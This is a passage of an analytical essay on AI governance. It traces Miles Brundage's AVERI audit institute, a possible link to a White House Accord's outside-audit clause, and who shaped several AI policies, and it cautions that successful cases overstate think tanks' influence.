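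Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) on 15 January 2026. He told Kahn that companies "kind of write their own rules" on outside testing because nobody forces them to do more. AVERI researches how audits should work and pushes for policies that would require or encourage them, but it doesn't carry them out. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies or startups to do that.

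Alongside the launch, Brundage and more than 30 co-authors published a paper that describes four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is close to what companies already do, with some testing by third parties who have limited access. Level 4 would be reliable enough for countries to base a treaty on. Auditors are hard to find because the people who understand both AI and regulation can earn more at the companies they would be auditing. Brundage suggested mixed teams drawn from accounting, cybersecurity, safety nonprofits and universities.

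AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI systems and writes standards for them, so it stands to gain if audits become normal. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also contributed, as did some current and former staff of frontier AI companies, but no executives did.

Brundage thought that business customers, insurers, investors or governments might eventually push companies into audits. A government acted first, eight and a half months after the launch, when the White House Accord committed six companies to outside auditors or evaluators.

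No source cited so far connects AVERI with the Accord. Kahn wrote in January and couldn't have known about it, and the accounts described earlier don't identify who proposed the auditing clause. That is only weak evidence against a link, since Brundage's institute could have advised officials or companies in private. But there are plenty of other explanations for the clause. The EU's code and the FRONTIER Act already included outside evaluators, and listed companies have had independent auditors for generations. The Hugging Face attack in July also gave the White House and the companies a reason to promise outside checks, regardless of who had written about them before.

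Better evidence may arrive by the end of January 2027, when the companies' minimum internal standards are due. If those standards or the first audit contracts use AVERI's four levels, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that AVERI influenced how the audits work, but it wouldn't show that AVERI put the clause in the Accord.

### The settings at each step

| Policy | First proposals | Who took them to officials | Who wrote the text | Who changed it |
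|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | CSET and a national commission, drawing on company research | Think tank authors who joined the government | Government | Other agencies and chipmakers; later a new president |
| US compute threshold | Institutes, universities and companies | RAND, through former officials | White House staff, reportedly with RAND drafts | A new president revoked it |
| EU compute threshold | Probably the same literature | Unclear | EU negotiators | No one so far |
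| California's SB 53 | Advocacy groups; companies for the safety frameworks | A state senator and an academic-led group | The legislature | Companies and the governor |
| EU code of practice | EU legislators | The AI Office, which recruited researchers | Academics and institute staff | Companies, governments and the chairs themselves |
| Outside audits in the Accord | Universities, companies and institutes | Unknown | The White House and companies, in unknown shares | Too early to say |

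Nonprofit institutes and universities were involved mostly early in the development of these policies, while governments and companies were involved mostly late. The strongest links are people who moved between these types of institution, such as Khan and Matheny, or whom a government brought in to write, such as Bengio and Bommasani.

But all five cases start from a policy that exists, and failed efforts rarely get this much attention. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen officials about the chip controls, while memos that officials never read don't get that kind of reporting. When Matheny asked in the White House how many other opportunities like the chip controls there might be, Buchanan thought there were some but knew of none on that scale. Khan's career is one of the best outcomes anyone has had, so it would give a young analyst too optimistic a view of their own chances.

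Even recent failures are easy to overlook. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported in May that David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg had helped talk the president out of signing an AI order, less than two weeks before he signed the voluntary one. Some people in government had presumably spent weeks on the version he dropped, but their names aren't in any table of successes.

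A fairer way to measure influence would be to list every recommendation that a group of institutes made in 2021 and check five years later which had been adopted. Khan's paper from that January suggests the results would be mixed. Washington restricted the chipmaking tools, and Congress funded American chip factories in 2022, as he had advised. But Washington has also imposed tariffs for economic reasons and acted without allies, both of which he advised against.
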